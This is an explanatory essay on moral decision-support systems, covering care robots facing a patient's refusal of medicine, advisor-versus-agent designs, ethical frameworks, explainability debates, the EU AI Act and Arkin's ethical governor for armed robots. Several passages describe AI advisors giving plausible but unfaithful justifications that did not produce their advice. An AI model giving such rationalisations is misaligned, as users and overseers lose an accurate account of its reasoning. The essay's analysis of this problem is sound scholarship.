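# Explainable interfaces for moral decision support: showing value trade-offs to people with different ethical views

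## What is a moral decision-support system?

A moral decision-support system is software, or a robot, that helps a person make a moral decision but leaves the decision to them. Such systems matter most when values conflict. For example, a patient may refuse to take a medicine after a care robot reminds them. The robot can drop the matter and return to its waiting position, warn the patient that it will tell a supervisor, or tell the supervisor at once.

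Each option has a drawback. Leaving the matter alone respects the patient's autonomy, her right to decide about her own treatment, but without the medicine she may be harmed or miss its benefits. A warning puts pressure on her, and telling the supervisor puts more, because it involves someone with authority over her care. This is a value trade-off, a choice in which serving one value means compromising another.

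Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, work through how an eldercare robot with seven duties should respond when a patient refuses medicine. Some of these duties concern the robot's own upkeep and commitments. The duties that make the refusal hard to handle are preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the designers of a robot for the same task assume that the patient is a competent adult. The case is easier if the patient is confused, because the refusal then carries less weight. In a psychology study, Arriaga and co-authors gave each of 524 participants one of eight versions of the dilemma, which varied whether the carer was a human or a robot, whether the carer stressed the losses from skipping the medicine or the gains from taking it, and whether the carer respected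 the refusal.

Even the list of values is open to dispute. Robohub's *Survey evaluate ethics of health related privacy with care robots* describes a robot that has to weigh its duty of care against the privacy and autonomy of Annie, a patient who lives at home. The seven duties listed by Liao and colleagues do not include privacy. A completely accurate display of their robot's reasoning would therefore omit a value that some users would put first.

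### Advisor and agent

*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (Kim and Ahn, 2026) defines an artificial moral advisor as a system that supports a person's ethical reasoning without making the decision. It contrasts this with an artificial moral agent, which acts on its own judgment. Both can use the same kind of decision rule. Anderson's *MedEthEx*, an early advisor for health care workers, uses a rule that a learning program extracted from example cases, and a nurse who consults it can ignore the answer. The same line of research then put such a rule into a robot that itself chooses when to remind a patient and when to notify a supervisor by e-mail.

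By this test, Liao and colleagues' care robot is an agent, since it ranks its possible actions and performs the top one. It becomes decision support if a person decides whether to act on the ranking. That person can hardly be the supervisor, because asking her whether she should be told something would already tell her. A care aide on the ward could instead receive the robot's advice and decide what to do.

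There is a case for letting the robot decide without an aide. According to *Machine ethics in care*, a robot that works without permanent human supervision needs some capacity for moral decisions, and a robot saves little labour if an aide must approve every warning. The designers writing in Scientific American accept autonomous machines, but they would not let a machine decide alone where ethicists disagree about the right answer. If they are right, decision support will have to handle the contested cases, where its users will also disagree with each other, which accounts for much of the difficulty of designing these systems.

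A system meant to advise can also gradually end up making the decisions. If an aide follows every recommendation without reading it, the aide is only formally the decision-maker.

### What the system gives its user

In *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making*, Poszler and Lange (2024) reviewed 45 publications and found that scholars distinguish systems that guide users through their own deliberation, systems that give advice based on the user's values, and systems that replace the user's decision. The definition used here excludes systems that replace the decision. Poszler and Lange also distinguish help with the process of deciding from help with the outcome, and these two kinds of help can be divided further by what the user actually receives.

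Some systems give a verdict, which in the refusal case would be "warn her". MedEthEx returns the course of action that its rule selects. *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, describes an algorithm that advises on a wider range of dilemmas in medical institutions.

A ranking contains more information than a verdict alone. The robot described by Liao and colleagues ranks the warning first, telling the supervisor second, and leaving the matter third. An aide who saw only the verdict might take the warning as a concession to the patient's autonomy. The full ranking would show her that the system ranks reporting the patient above letting the refusal stand, but not how close the options were.

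Other designs present several perspectives. In Kim and Ahn's design, several language models explore principles independently, produce counterarguments and score the considerations for and against an option. *Self++* (2026), a design for assistants in virtual and augmented reality, includes an advisor that offers evidence and counterfactuals (accounts of what would happen under a different choice) instead of one best answer, and can remind users of priorities they stated earlier. For the aide, such an advisor might describe the patient's likely condition tomorrow under each option and give the strongest argument for each.

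Finally, a system can limit itself to asking questions. *AI as IA* (2025) contrasts the advisor as a superior moral expert with a Socratic interlocutor that prompts the user to think harder. A good opening question would be, "Do you know why she is refusing?" This approach deliberately leaves the most work with the user, which may be a burden for an aide with six other patients.

Any of these outputs can be based on values that the designers chose or on the user's own. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) discusses assistants that recommend how users can best live up to their own principles, and warns that such assistants may become echo chambers.

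### Ethical frameworks and the refusal

Users also differ in their ethical frameworks, their general views of what makes acts right. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one likely to bring about the greatest net good for everyone it affects. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the classic defenders of this view, measured that good by pleasure and displeasure. A utilitarian aide would start with what the medicine does, so she would treat a missed blood thinner differently from a missed vitamin tablet. She would also count the patient's annoyance at a warning along with the medical risk.

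In duty-based ethics, or deontology, an act can be wrong even when its results are good. Immanuel Kant grounded duties in respect for persons as rational beings. W. D. Ross listed several duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring others, and held that a stronger duty can override any of them in a particular case. Liao and colleagues' robot follows Ross's pattern. A duty-minded aide would first consider that a competent adult has said no, and that a warning may amount to a threat.

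Virtue ethics goes back to Aristotle and holds that the right act is what a person of good character would do in the circumstances. An honest and kind carer would probably ask the patient why she is refusing before choosing among the three options, and would take care with the tone of any warning. The framework is hard to apply to a robot that acts alone, because it is unclear what a robot's character would be. It suits decision support better because the aide using the system has a character.

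Role ethicists, many of whom draw on Confucian thought, derive obligations from the positions people hold towards one another, such as nurse and patient or daughter and mother. They would first ask how the people involved are related. A daughter may plead in situations where a paid carer should not. If an aide's job includes reporting missed doses, the aide has a reason to tell the supervisor about them, and a visiting friend does not share that reason.

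Medicine has its own working list, the four principles of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not harming the patient), beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare) and justice (distributing care fairly). The principles have no fixed order, and people with different ethical frameworks can share them. Someone who reasons this way would first check whether the refusal is autonomous, meaning that the patient understands what skipping the dose will do and is free of pressure, pain and irrational fear. Only after that would they weigh harm and benefit. Justice matters little here unless the supervisor's time is short and other patients need it.

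People who reason in these different ways may still agree on the warning. The utilitarian may accept it because it prevents harm with little downside, and the role ethicist because a carer has a duty to tell a patient before reporting her. An aide who sees only the word "warn" doesn't learn these reasons, and if the system gives reasons from only one framework, she may not recognise any of them as her own.

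### Explanation, justification and faithfulness

When the aide asks why the robot advised a warning, she could be asking for an explanation or a justification. An explanation describes how the system reached its output. A justification gives reasons that support the advice, whether or not those reasons produced it. Human advisors tend to give both together, but software can easily give one without the other.

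Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, sketch a decision procedure for a hospital robot. In its idealised form, the robot uses moral principles to rule out forbidden options, calculates which of the remaining options best serve its goal, and picks one at random if several are left. Suppose the procedure is applied to the patient's refusal, and both warning the patient and telling the supervisor are left. If the program picks the warning, "The program picked the warning at random from two permitted options" is a true explanation, but it gives the aide no reason to prefer the warning. "A warning lets the patient reconsider before anyone else hears of her refusal" is a good justification, but it doesn't explain the program's choice, because this reason played no part in the random pick.

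A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the output. In this example, only the sentence about the random draw does so. Baum and colleagues see the same danger in systems whose inner workings nobody can read. Designers could reconstruct arguments for such a system's choices afterwards, but they leave open the problem that these arguments might be rationalisations that miss the true reasons. This problem is pressing for language models because, as Kim and Ahn note, a model given the same dilemma twice can reach different judgments and give different reasons. Both sets of reasons may read well, but the aide cannot tell from them what determined the answer.

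Plausible justifications are fairly easy to construct. For an experiment on advice, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) required dilemmas with two options and two opposed values. Each value favours one option, but a skilled advisor can argue for either option from either value. One advisor in the design recommends the option that a participant's values favour but argues from the value she ranks lower. Another recommends the other option but argues from the value she ranks higher. The same is possible in the care case. Concern for autonomy can support the warning, which gives the patient a chance to decide before others step in, and concern about harm can support leaving her alone, since a patient who feels watched may start hiding the pills.

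It matters whether a justification is faithful because the aide usually cannot check everything the argument rests on. She depends on the system for some of the facts and cannot see which considerations it left out. If she could check all of this, she could weigh the argument herself, wherever it came from. A justification helps her judge the current recommendation, but she will need advice again, and a faithful explanation helps her judge the system that gives it.

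One way to get both is to have the system make its decision from reasons and record them. Baum and colleagues propose this, and so do Liao and colleagues, whose system represents each option as an argument that other arguments can attack. Their explanation for the warning is essentially that preventing some harm overrides both the failure to do some good and the intrusion on autonomy. They call an action justified when the argument for it survives the attacks. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, because surviving shows only that the action fits the system's own principle, and a bad principle would justify bad actions in the same way. But an aide who puts autonomy first can understand the explanation, reject it, and know exactly where she disagrees with it.

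### What "legible" demands

Advice is legible when the intended user can see which values conflict, how the system ranked them and what would change the result. Publishing the code reveals little of this. Liao and colleagues describe a robot whose entire ethical principle fits on part of a page, as ten rows of seven whole numbers. Each number sets a minimum for how one action must compare with another on one duty. Even if the robot's screen displayed every row, an aide reading them would not know whether the risk of harm had outranked her patient's refusal. A logical proof doesn't solve this problem either. Liao and colleagues note that a trace of deductive steps may be transparent to some people but will stay opaque to others.

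Weights, the numbers that some systems attach to values, explain only part of a system's advice, though they look easier to understand. If the aide reads that harm counts for 0.6 and autonomy for 0.4, she does not learn how much harm the system predicts from this missed dose, or whether equal weights would have changed the advice. Baum and colleagues make a similar complaint about computer advisors to judges and politicians, who in a democracy need more than "naked numbers and probabilities".

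A legible message for the aide might read: "Missing this dose risks some harm. A warning puts pressure on the patient's right to refuse. The system ranked the harm higher. If she could safely take the dose tonight, it would advise leaving the matter." The last sentence is the most useful, but also the hardest to produce, because the system has to work out its advice again under changed facts. Baum and colleagues want explanations that let a person arrive at the robot's result independently, which suggests testing an explanation by describing a new patient to the aide and seeing whether she can predict the advice.

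Whether an explanation is legible depends on the reader. The engineer who built the robot can work with the ten rows, and a medical ethicist will understand "nonmaleficence", but the patient, who has a fair claim to know why the robot is warning her, needs different wording. A legible explanation may also not be faithful to how the robot made its decision. The robot that chose at random could show a list of sensible considerations for and against the warning, and the aide could not tell from the screen that none of them had affected the choice.

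## Why should a moral advisor show the values behind its advice?

An aide with six patients may well prefer a screen that shows only the words "warn her". She can read it at a glance, and it is cheaper to build than a clear explanation. Philosophers who have proposed artificial moral advisors disagree about how much more she needs to see, largely because they disagree about what the advice is for.

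### An ideal observer with the user's values

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) start from the ways people fall short of their own standards. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where the bin's contents will go. People also let prejudice distort their judgments, and sometimes they judge well but act badly out of anger or weakness of will. Giubilini and Savulescu propose software that collects the relevant facts, applies moral criteria the user supplies, and reports which option meets them best.

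The model for this software is the ideal observer, which the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952 as part of a theory of what moral statements mean. Roughly, to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them at once. It is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise resembles a normal person. Critics objected that no human being fits the description. Giubilini and Savulescu think software could come closer.

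Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor is a version of Firth's observer, but its judgments depend on the user's principles, whereas Firth's observer is absolute, meaning that its judgments make no reference to what any particular person likes or believes. They make this change partly to respect the user's autonomy and partly because software needs some test of which facts are relevant, which the user's values provide. A group of moral experts would set outer limits, so that the program never advises anyone to kill or steal. Within those limits, a user could answer questions from which the software works out her rules, or pick a ready-made version programmed by experts, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian advisor.

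The user sees the advice, and possibly a ranking of the other options by how well they match her standards. The design does not require the software to show the value judgment on which the advice depends. The aide might therefore read only "leave the matter", rather than "if a competent refusal matters more to you than a small health risk, leave the matter". A user who entered her own values may remember them, but one who chose the Catholic version because she did not know which principles apply cannot supply the missing condition herself.

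Giubilini and Savulescu also think that advice that seems wrong to the user can help her move towards reflective equilibrium, a state in which her general principles and her judgments about particular cases fit together. If a utilitarian advisor tells her to give half her income to charity, she may decide to give a third of her income instead, or she may decide that she is not a utilitarian. But she can only revise her principles if she knows that the advice followed from them. If she sees only the amount, she may assume that the software made a mistake.

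### An assistant that asks questions

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant that gives no moral verdicts. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, calls an expanded version SocrAI, after the dialogues in which Socrates led people to definitions by questioning them. The program keeps asking the user questions to improve her ability to evaluate her own moral beliefs. It can supply facts and point out when she uses a moral term loosely or makes two claims that contradict each other. It can also advise her on how to carry out a decision she has already made.

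The aide might plan to tell the supervisor because the patient's safety comes first. The assistant might then ask the aide whether she would do the same over a vitamin tablet. If she would not, she has learned that safety does not always come first for her. The exchange shows her own values, and she may not have known that she ranked them this way.

A Socratic assistant has values to show even if it never gives advice. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* describes the Socratic machine as committed to no ethical perspective designed in advance, but that neutrality is hard to maintain. Volkman and Gabriels (2023) note in *AI Moral Enhancement* that Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to evaluate whether a user's judgment is ethically plausible, which brings in some substantive view of ethics. The choice of questions also makes neutrality difficult. A question about vitamin tablets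 draws the aide's attention to outcomes, while "What did you promise her?" draws it to duties.

### Authority machines and inspiration machines

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that it matters how people learn from a moral advisor. If a friend tells you that it is raining, you believe it because you trust him, so any reason to doubt him is a reason to doubt the rain. If he points at the window, you can see the rain for yourself. An authority machine gives moral advice for users to take at face value, while an inspiration machine gives them material for making up their own minds. Landes and colleagues want advisors to be inspiration machines because, in their view, something counts as moral enhancement only if it improves a person's motives, and obedience does not.

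They place Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor among the authority machines. People tend to think their own values are superior to other people's, so they will readily trust a machine that runs on those values, and they may feel that their moral work is done once they have set it up. They endorse the Socratic assistant, but they do not think that a machine is Socratic just because it asks questions instead of making statements. "Are you sure you want to order steak?" can work as a command, while a claim that steak is right because it brings the most pleasure can start someone thinking, because it gives a reason that she can reject.

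By that standard, Landes and colleagues seem to have judged Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor too quickly. They say that such a system operates as an authority machine if it offers no reasons for its recommendations. Once the screen shows the "if" half of the conditional, the aide has a reason she can dispute. Whether the advisor shows its values therefore largely determines whether it operates as an authority machine.

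Inspiration also depends less on the advisor's honesty. In one of their examples, a colleague jokes, as he always does, that a biologist has botched the statistics in her new paper. She thinks back over the draft and finds a real mistake. A moral advisor could similarly help by raising considerations that played no part in its output, as long as the aide can check them for herself.

### Autonomy and moral understanding

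One argument for showing values appeals to the user's autonomy. A moral decision is her own only if she acts on reasons she has assessed, and she cannot assess reasons that she has not been given and cannot work out. A verdict alone gives her no reasons, so if she simply acts on it, she leaves the advisor to assess them for her.

Philosophers who study moral deference, the practice of holding a moral belief because someone else holds it, have developed this argument. Landes and colleagues draw on Alison Hills, who separates moral knowledge from moral understanding. A speaker can pass on the knowledge that stealing from a friend is wrong, but to understand why it is wrong, the listener has to grasp for herself how the facts and reasons connect. She can also apply that understanding to new cases. If the system tells the aide to warn a patient who has refused a blood thinner, the verdict alone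 will not help her the next night, when another patient refuses a sleeping tablet. She would be better prepared if she knew that the risk of harm had decided the first case.

Other philosophers object to deference for different reasons. Robert Howell argues that someone who becomes a vegan solely because a philosopher friend told her to behaves well without the virtue that would normally lead to such behaviour. Roger Crisp holds that deference conflicts with practical wisdom. Iskra Fileva argues that members of a moral community owe it to one another to use their own judgment, and that those who merely defer free-ride on other people's efforts to catch mistakes. Fileva's argument supports displaying values more strongly than Howell's does, because the aide can hardly question a ranking that she cannot see. The virtue Howell describes takes practice, which a display cannot provide.

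Yet people regularly defer to wise friends, often without hearing their full reasons, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. Giubilini and Savulescu observe that everyone relies at some point on people they treat as moral experts, and Paulina Sliwa defended the practice in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012). If an aide calls an experienced nurse at two in the morning and the nurse says, "Let her sleep and ask again at breakfast," the aide does nothing wrong by taking the advice, and she may be too tired to reason well alone.

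But her trust is based on having watched this nurse treat patients, knowing roughly what the nurse cares about, and being able to ask why. She has none of this with new software. The example does show that an advisor need not give full reasons every time, and Fileva herself allows deference in some cases. Still, the aide should know what the system values before she relies on it, and she should be able to get its reasons when she asks.

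A user who chooses the values in an ideal-observer design does not thereby determine its advice, because a value such as autonomy can count for or against the same warning. If the software applies that value one way without showing her, the advice depends on a moral judgment she did not make. Her choice of values is therefore not enough to protect her autonomy, though defenders of the design can argue that it is.

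### Justifying the decision to other people

Staff in a hospital or care home must be able to justify their moral decisions to patients, families and colleagues. If they let a patient skip a dose, her daughter may ask why, and the next shift will want to know too. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (Byrnes and Robinson, 2025) argues that this gives staff a strong reason not to rely on a program that returns only a recommendation. When duties conflict, justifying a decision means explaining why the considerations on one side outweighed those on the other, and staff can't do that from the recommendation alone.

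The main example is based on a case that one author met as a clinical ethicist. A 17-year-old who had lived with HIV since birth was in hospital for minor treatment when he began to refuse his antiretroviral drugs. He understood his situation well. The nurses were distressed at the thought of either letting him stop or forcing him to take the drugs. The ethicist agreed that staff may sometimes override a patient's refusal of a life-saving medicine, especially when one dose is enough. But staff would have had to force the drugs on this patient twice a day, indefinitely, and the long-term benefits depended on his cooperation. Once the team saw that difference, they could explain their position to his family and to colleagues.

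If a program had recommended honouring the refusal, the nurses could have inferred that autonomy had outweighed health. Byrnes and Robinson think that even showing the exact weights would add nothing useful, much like explaining a football team's win by saying that it scored more points. They conclude that the most transparent systems available still fail, because neither users nor programmers can find out why the software weighted the considerations as it did.

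This is a serious objection to any screen that shows only values and numbers, but its conclusion goes further than the example supports. The nurses benefited from a comparison with a similar case that has a different answer. A program could find such a comparison by running its advice again with "one dose" in place of "twice a day, indefinitely", if the number of doses is among its inputs. The output would still not show why repeated force is worse than a single use, but the nurses could probably explain that to the family without help.

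Critics of requiring a moral advisor to explain itself reply that people cannot explain themselves very well either. *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu, 2022) points out that people often have strong moral intuitions without knowing where these come from or how much each factor contributed. A hospital that accepts such judgments from people seems to apply a double standard when it asks more of software.

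The same objection has a history in the wider debate about medical AI. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviews the arguments in 44 papers on AI decision-support systems published since 2016. It traces the objection to Alex London, who wrote in 2019 that doctors use some drugs because trials show they work, although nobody understands how. Seventeen of the papers hold that such systems must be explainable by default, and 27 disagree. Ten of the 27 say that the need for explanation depends on the context, such as the risk involved or the lack of an alternative. Many of the others would accept statistical evidence of performance and openness about matters such as risks and intended uses. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, an article from April 2025, still describes two opposed camps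 and attributes the stalemate partly to a lack of empirical data.

These numbers don't establish what a moral advisor should show, because the review covers medical AI in general, including systems that read images, and the 27 papers may be wrong. The review also reports a more relevant view, held by several writers, that the need for explanation grows with the moral implications of the decision a system informs. On that view, advice on whether to override a patient's refusal would need more explanation than most medical software gives.

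The double-standard objection is also much weaker in ethics than in medicine. Doctors can trust a drug they do not understand because trials have measured its outcomes. Software can learn to spot early lung cancer because later evidence shows which old scans contained cancer. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues contrast this with METHAD, the clinical ethics algorithm, which would learn from the verdicts of ethics committees. Later evidence cannot show in the same way whether a committee was right to honour a patient's refusal of treatment. Without such a check, people have to judge moral advice largely by the reasons given for it.

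Demaree-Cotton and colleagues argue that the opacity of human judgment is a reason for software to show its values. They imagine a committee that sees how the software weighted autonomy against the patient's welfare and thinks welfare should count for more. To explain its disagreement, the committee has to state a reason it might otherwise have left unspoken. Holding software to a higher standard of explanation than people can therefore lead people to explain themselves better, which would help patients more than software that explained its advice as poorly as people explain theirs.

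### Correcting mistakes about values

Suppose the robot advises the aide to tell the supervisor at once, and the aide thinks this is wrong. Someone may have recorded a vitamin tablet as a blood thinner, or the designers may have given the patient's autonomy too little weight. The advice on the screen would be the same in both cases, so she can't tell from it which error occurred. She can correct the record herself, but a bad weight will also affect future patients, and she has to raise it with whoever controls the system.

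The argument from contestability extends this case to any moral advisor, because each will have some of its values wrong, at least for some situations. People can correct an error only if they can find it. A verdict alone does not show whether a fact or a value produced it, so errors of value will tend to go uncorrected. Byrnes and Robinson fear that bugs and gaps in the training data would become entrenched if a hospital treated the program's recommendations as binding.

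An advisor's record of a user's values can also go out of date. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini et al., 2024) criticises advisors that run on a fixed set of values, because people's values often change and people do not always recognise the ones they hold. An aide who told her advisor in her first month that safety always comes first may think differently after a year on the ward. If the screen shows her the old setting, she may notice that it no longer matches her view.

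Some writers on medical AI want people to be able to challenge a system's suggestion without the system having to explain it. Freyer and colleagues cite Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who ask for enough information to do this, including how the system uses data, what biases it may have, how well it performs and what part it plays in the decision. That may be enough for a system that diagnoses tumours, but it leaves out values. The aide cannot use an accuracy figure to argue that a competent refusal deserves more respect.

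Byrnes and Robinson pose a dilemma. If staff are free to ignore the program, they will follow it only when it agrees with them, so there is little point in consulting it. If they must follow it, nobody can stop a bad recommendation. They believe that a human ethicist largely escapes this dilemma because she gives reasons, which make her advice harder to dismiss, and because staff can argue with her. A system that shows its values could share some of this advantage. For example, an aide who dislikes the advice to tell the supervisor would have to consider the predicted harm and explain why it should not decide the matter tonight.

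Byrnes and Robinson doubt that a language model could supply such reasons for another program's advice. They compare the model to an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to get to the golf course, then searches online for the reasons doctors usually give. The comparison is an objection to unfaithful explanations, but not to a system that reports the values it actually used.

Explanations may also create false confidence. Some of the papers in Freyer and colleagues' review call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold". An additional method produces these explanations for a model that nobody can read, and they can make users feel safe while adding uncertainties of their own. They may also strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgment over one's own. Da Silva, whose work is included in the review, argues that they could even provide justifications for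 biased decisions.

Three of the papers that share these doubts conclude that medicine should use only models simple enough to explain by design, such as decision trees. A moral advisor that works from a short list of duties can meet this standard more easily than a system that reads scans. But an aide may trust even a faithful explanation too much because it sounds sensible, and only experiments on reliance can show how often that happens.

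### Does advice wear away moral skill?

Even good advice might harm its users in the long run. Shannon Vallor calls this danger moral deskilling. People who hand their moral problems to a machine stop practising and get worse at noticing and weighing what matters. Landes and colleagues compare this to satellite navigation, citing a 2020 study that linked habitual use to worse spatial memory. They consider the moral loss more serious because moral skill, unlike map reading, is valuable in itself. They also ask what happens when the system breaks down. An aide who has followed its verdicts for two years is then no better at handling refusals than when she began, and may be worse.

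Poszler and Lange list moral deskilling among the effects on society that they draw from the literature, along with restricted moral progress and gaps in responsibility. The worry is common, but its support is mostly theoretical, and finding a route through a city is a poor model for dealing with a frightened patient. Landes and colleagues mention contrary evidence that professional players of the board game Go improved after studying how AI programs play.

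Whether people learn from a machine may depend on what they do with its output. A Go player studies a surprising move to work out why it is good, whereas a driver just turns left when the navigation voice tells her to. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks AI makes it easier for people to act as if they were more intelligent than to become more intelligent. Showing the values behind moral advice gives users something to study, and Freyer and colleagues mention a theory of automation according to which transparency reduces deskilling. But users can easily skip the reasons and follow the advice. They would get more practice if the system asked for their own judgment before showing its advice and the values behind it.

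It would also take more of her time. Landes and colleagues admit that moral reflection is tiring and that inspiration machines go against the expectation that assistants should make life easier. On a busy night, the aide has reason to want a short answer, as long as she can return to the reasons later.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains several duties to inform or explain, but none mentions moral advice. The strictest apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. People who oversee these systems must be able to interpret their output correctly and understand their capacities and limitations. Freyer and colleagues take this to mean that medical decision-support systems must be explainable, either by design or through post-hoc methods. But because the duty concerns interpreting outputs, a developer could argue that a clear manual and a trained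 user are enough. The duty does not explicitly require a system to reveal how it ranks autonomy against harm.

A moral advisor might not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. AI software that is a medical device can be high-risk, but an advisor that tells an aide whether to warn a patient does not obviously diagnose or treat anyone. The Act also lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage, and general moral advice is not on the list. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but only if the decision is based on a system from that list. A patient could not use this right if the system were high-risk only because it is a medical device.

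Article 50 covers more systems but requires less of their providers. They must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A chatbot that gives moral advice has to meet this duty, but can do so without mentioning any values. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

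## How do ethically governed robots decide, and what do they tell people?

The AI Act leaves engineers to work out how a machine could report the values behind a decision. Roboticists took up the problem in the late 2000s, when Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech designed software to stop armed robots from breaking the laws of war. Arkin called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. An ethical governor is a separate module that checks a robot's planned actions against ethical constraints before the robot acts. Later teams changed what the module checks and how much of its reasoning people can see.

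### A governor for armed robots

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner place the governor between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that performs it. The governor works from a set of constraints, each a record with several fields. One field marks the constraint as a prohibition or an obligation, another gives its origin, such as the laws of war, and another shows whether it is active. Two more describe it in ordinary English, one briefly and one in detail. The software itself tests a logical formula. For a prohibition that protects cultural sites, the formula is true when the robot has identified its target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

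When the robot proposes to fire, the governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, for example that the target is near a medical facility. It then tests every active prohibition against these statements and blocks the shot if any of them applies. If none does, the governor checks whether the robot has an obligation to fire. Obligations come from the rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers should use force on a particular mission. At least one obligation has to apply, so the governor also blocks a lawful shot that no order requires.

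A shot that passes both tests must still be proportionate, meaning the damage must not be excessive for what the attack achieves. The software searches weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with as little harm to civilians as possible. If it finds nothing acceptable, the robot holds its fire and continues the mission. When the governor intervenes, it notifies the robot's planning software, which can look for another course of action. It also reports to the operator which constraints the shot might have broken.

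Arkin and his co-authors describe the prohibitions as rights-based and the proportionality step as utilitarian. The order of the steps is therefore a moral position. No military gain can outweigh a prohibition, and the governor trades values against each other only among the shots the prohibitions allow. A utilitarian officer could object that the software never calculates the consequences of breaking a prohibition.

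A care home could write similar records for the patient who refuses her medicine. One prohibition might read "do not tell the supervisor about a refusal before warning the patient", with the home's policy listed as its origin. If the robot proposed to tell the supervisor at once, the governor would block the action and show the rule. The aide would then know which rule blocked the action, but not how much harm the delay might cause, because the governor would not have weighed that harm.

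The governor's decisions also depend on whether its statements about the world are true. Its designers assume that robots will one day identify targets accurately in battle, but concede that the technology could not yet do so in most situations. A care robot would have the same difficulty with a statement such as "the patient understands what skipping the dose will do". If that statement is false, the governor can reach the wrong decision even when it applies every rule correctly.

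### The responsibility advisor

The responsibility advisor is the part of Arkin's design that deals with people. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan wanted it to make clear who would be responsible if a robot did something unethical. Before a mission, the operator logs in, enters the date of her last training and chooses from missions that a commander has approved. The screen shows her each obligation to use force in plain language, one at a time, and she must accept them all. It then shows related cases from the news and the laws that applied to them. She reviews any prohibitions that have changed since her training, then types her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

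She can override the governor during the mission, but the procedure depends on whether she wants the robot to fire or to hold fire. To make it fire when the governor has blocked the shot, she needs the agreement of a second person, ideally her immediate superior. The screen lists each constraint the shot would violate and explains why, and she can ask for more detail, including the relevant law. She must tick off each violation separately. The system then reports the override. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the report would go to military lawyers, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks.

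The operator can act alone and at once to stop the robot from firing, without reading an explanation first. Arkin compares this to a big red button. She takes over responsibility for the result whether she overrides the robot to stop it from firing or to permit it to fire. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the override that permits firing, so that the system can err only by not firing.

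This asymmetry makes sense for weapons, where an unnecessary shot is usually worse than a missed one. The care case has no equally obvious safe option, because stopping the robot means the patient misses her dose. A designer who gave the aide a stop button with no explanation would already be favouring one side of the trade-off.

The advisor's explanations list the constraints that blocked the shot, so they are nearly faithful. Whether they are fully faithful depends on how well the English text matches the formula. In the cultural-site example, according to the detailed description, the law forbids attacks on cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion or art. But the formula covers any identified target near a landmark. An operator who read only the description might expect the robot to fire at a tank parked beside a museum, but the governor would block the shot.

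Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor by having an experimenter play an untrained user in two scenarios. One recreated a 2006 incident in which fighters had gathered in a cemetery, and the other was based on video of a helicopter crew ordered to kill a wounded man. In both, the advisor displayed the relevant obligations and prohibitions. This shows that the screens work, but an operator can tick a box without reading the text beside it. The team planned further experiments on whether the advisor makes people follow the laws of war more closely.

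The values in this system come from international treaties and from the orders for each mission. Operators, commanders and lawyers can read them, but the people the robot might shoot cannot. An operator who thinks the orders are too permissive can stop a shot immediately, but one who thinks the law is too strict has to persuade a colleague and answer to the lawyers afterwards.

### A governor between patient and caregiver

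Arkin's group later adapted the governor for health care. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes a version that Shim and Arkin designed for people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease often takes away control of the facial muscles, so a caregiver may not be able to tell from a patient's face what she feels. As a result, the patient can be stigmatised and receive worse care.

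This governor monitors a conversation between two people instead of checking a robot's plans. One part of the software detects cues such as raised voices and records them as logical statements. Rules then select a response, which may be a spoken remark or a gesture. If no cue triggers a rule, the robot does nothing.

No treaty defines when a nurse has spoken too sharply, so the robot's rules, unlike the laws of war, have to rest on somebody's view of a respectful conversation. A nurse may raise their voice out of contempt or because the patient is hard of hearing. The patient and the caregiver can notice that the robot has stepped in, but they can't dispute its reason unless they know which rule it applied. Dennis and Fisher report that ethical governors can justify their reasoning explicitly, so the robot could in principle tell them which rule it applied.

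### Simulating the consequences

Alan Winfield and his co-workers in Bristol built a different kind of governor, which they call a consequence engine. It simulates what would happen to the people and robots nearby if the robot took each available action, rather than relying on a list of forbidden acts. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) gives the example of a person walking towards a hole. A robot normally avoids bumping into people, but here a collision might prevent a fall.

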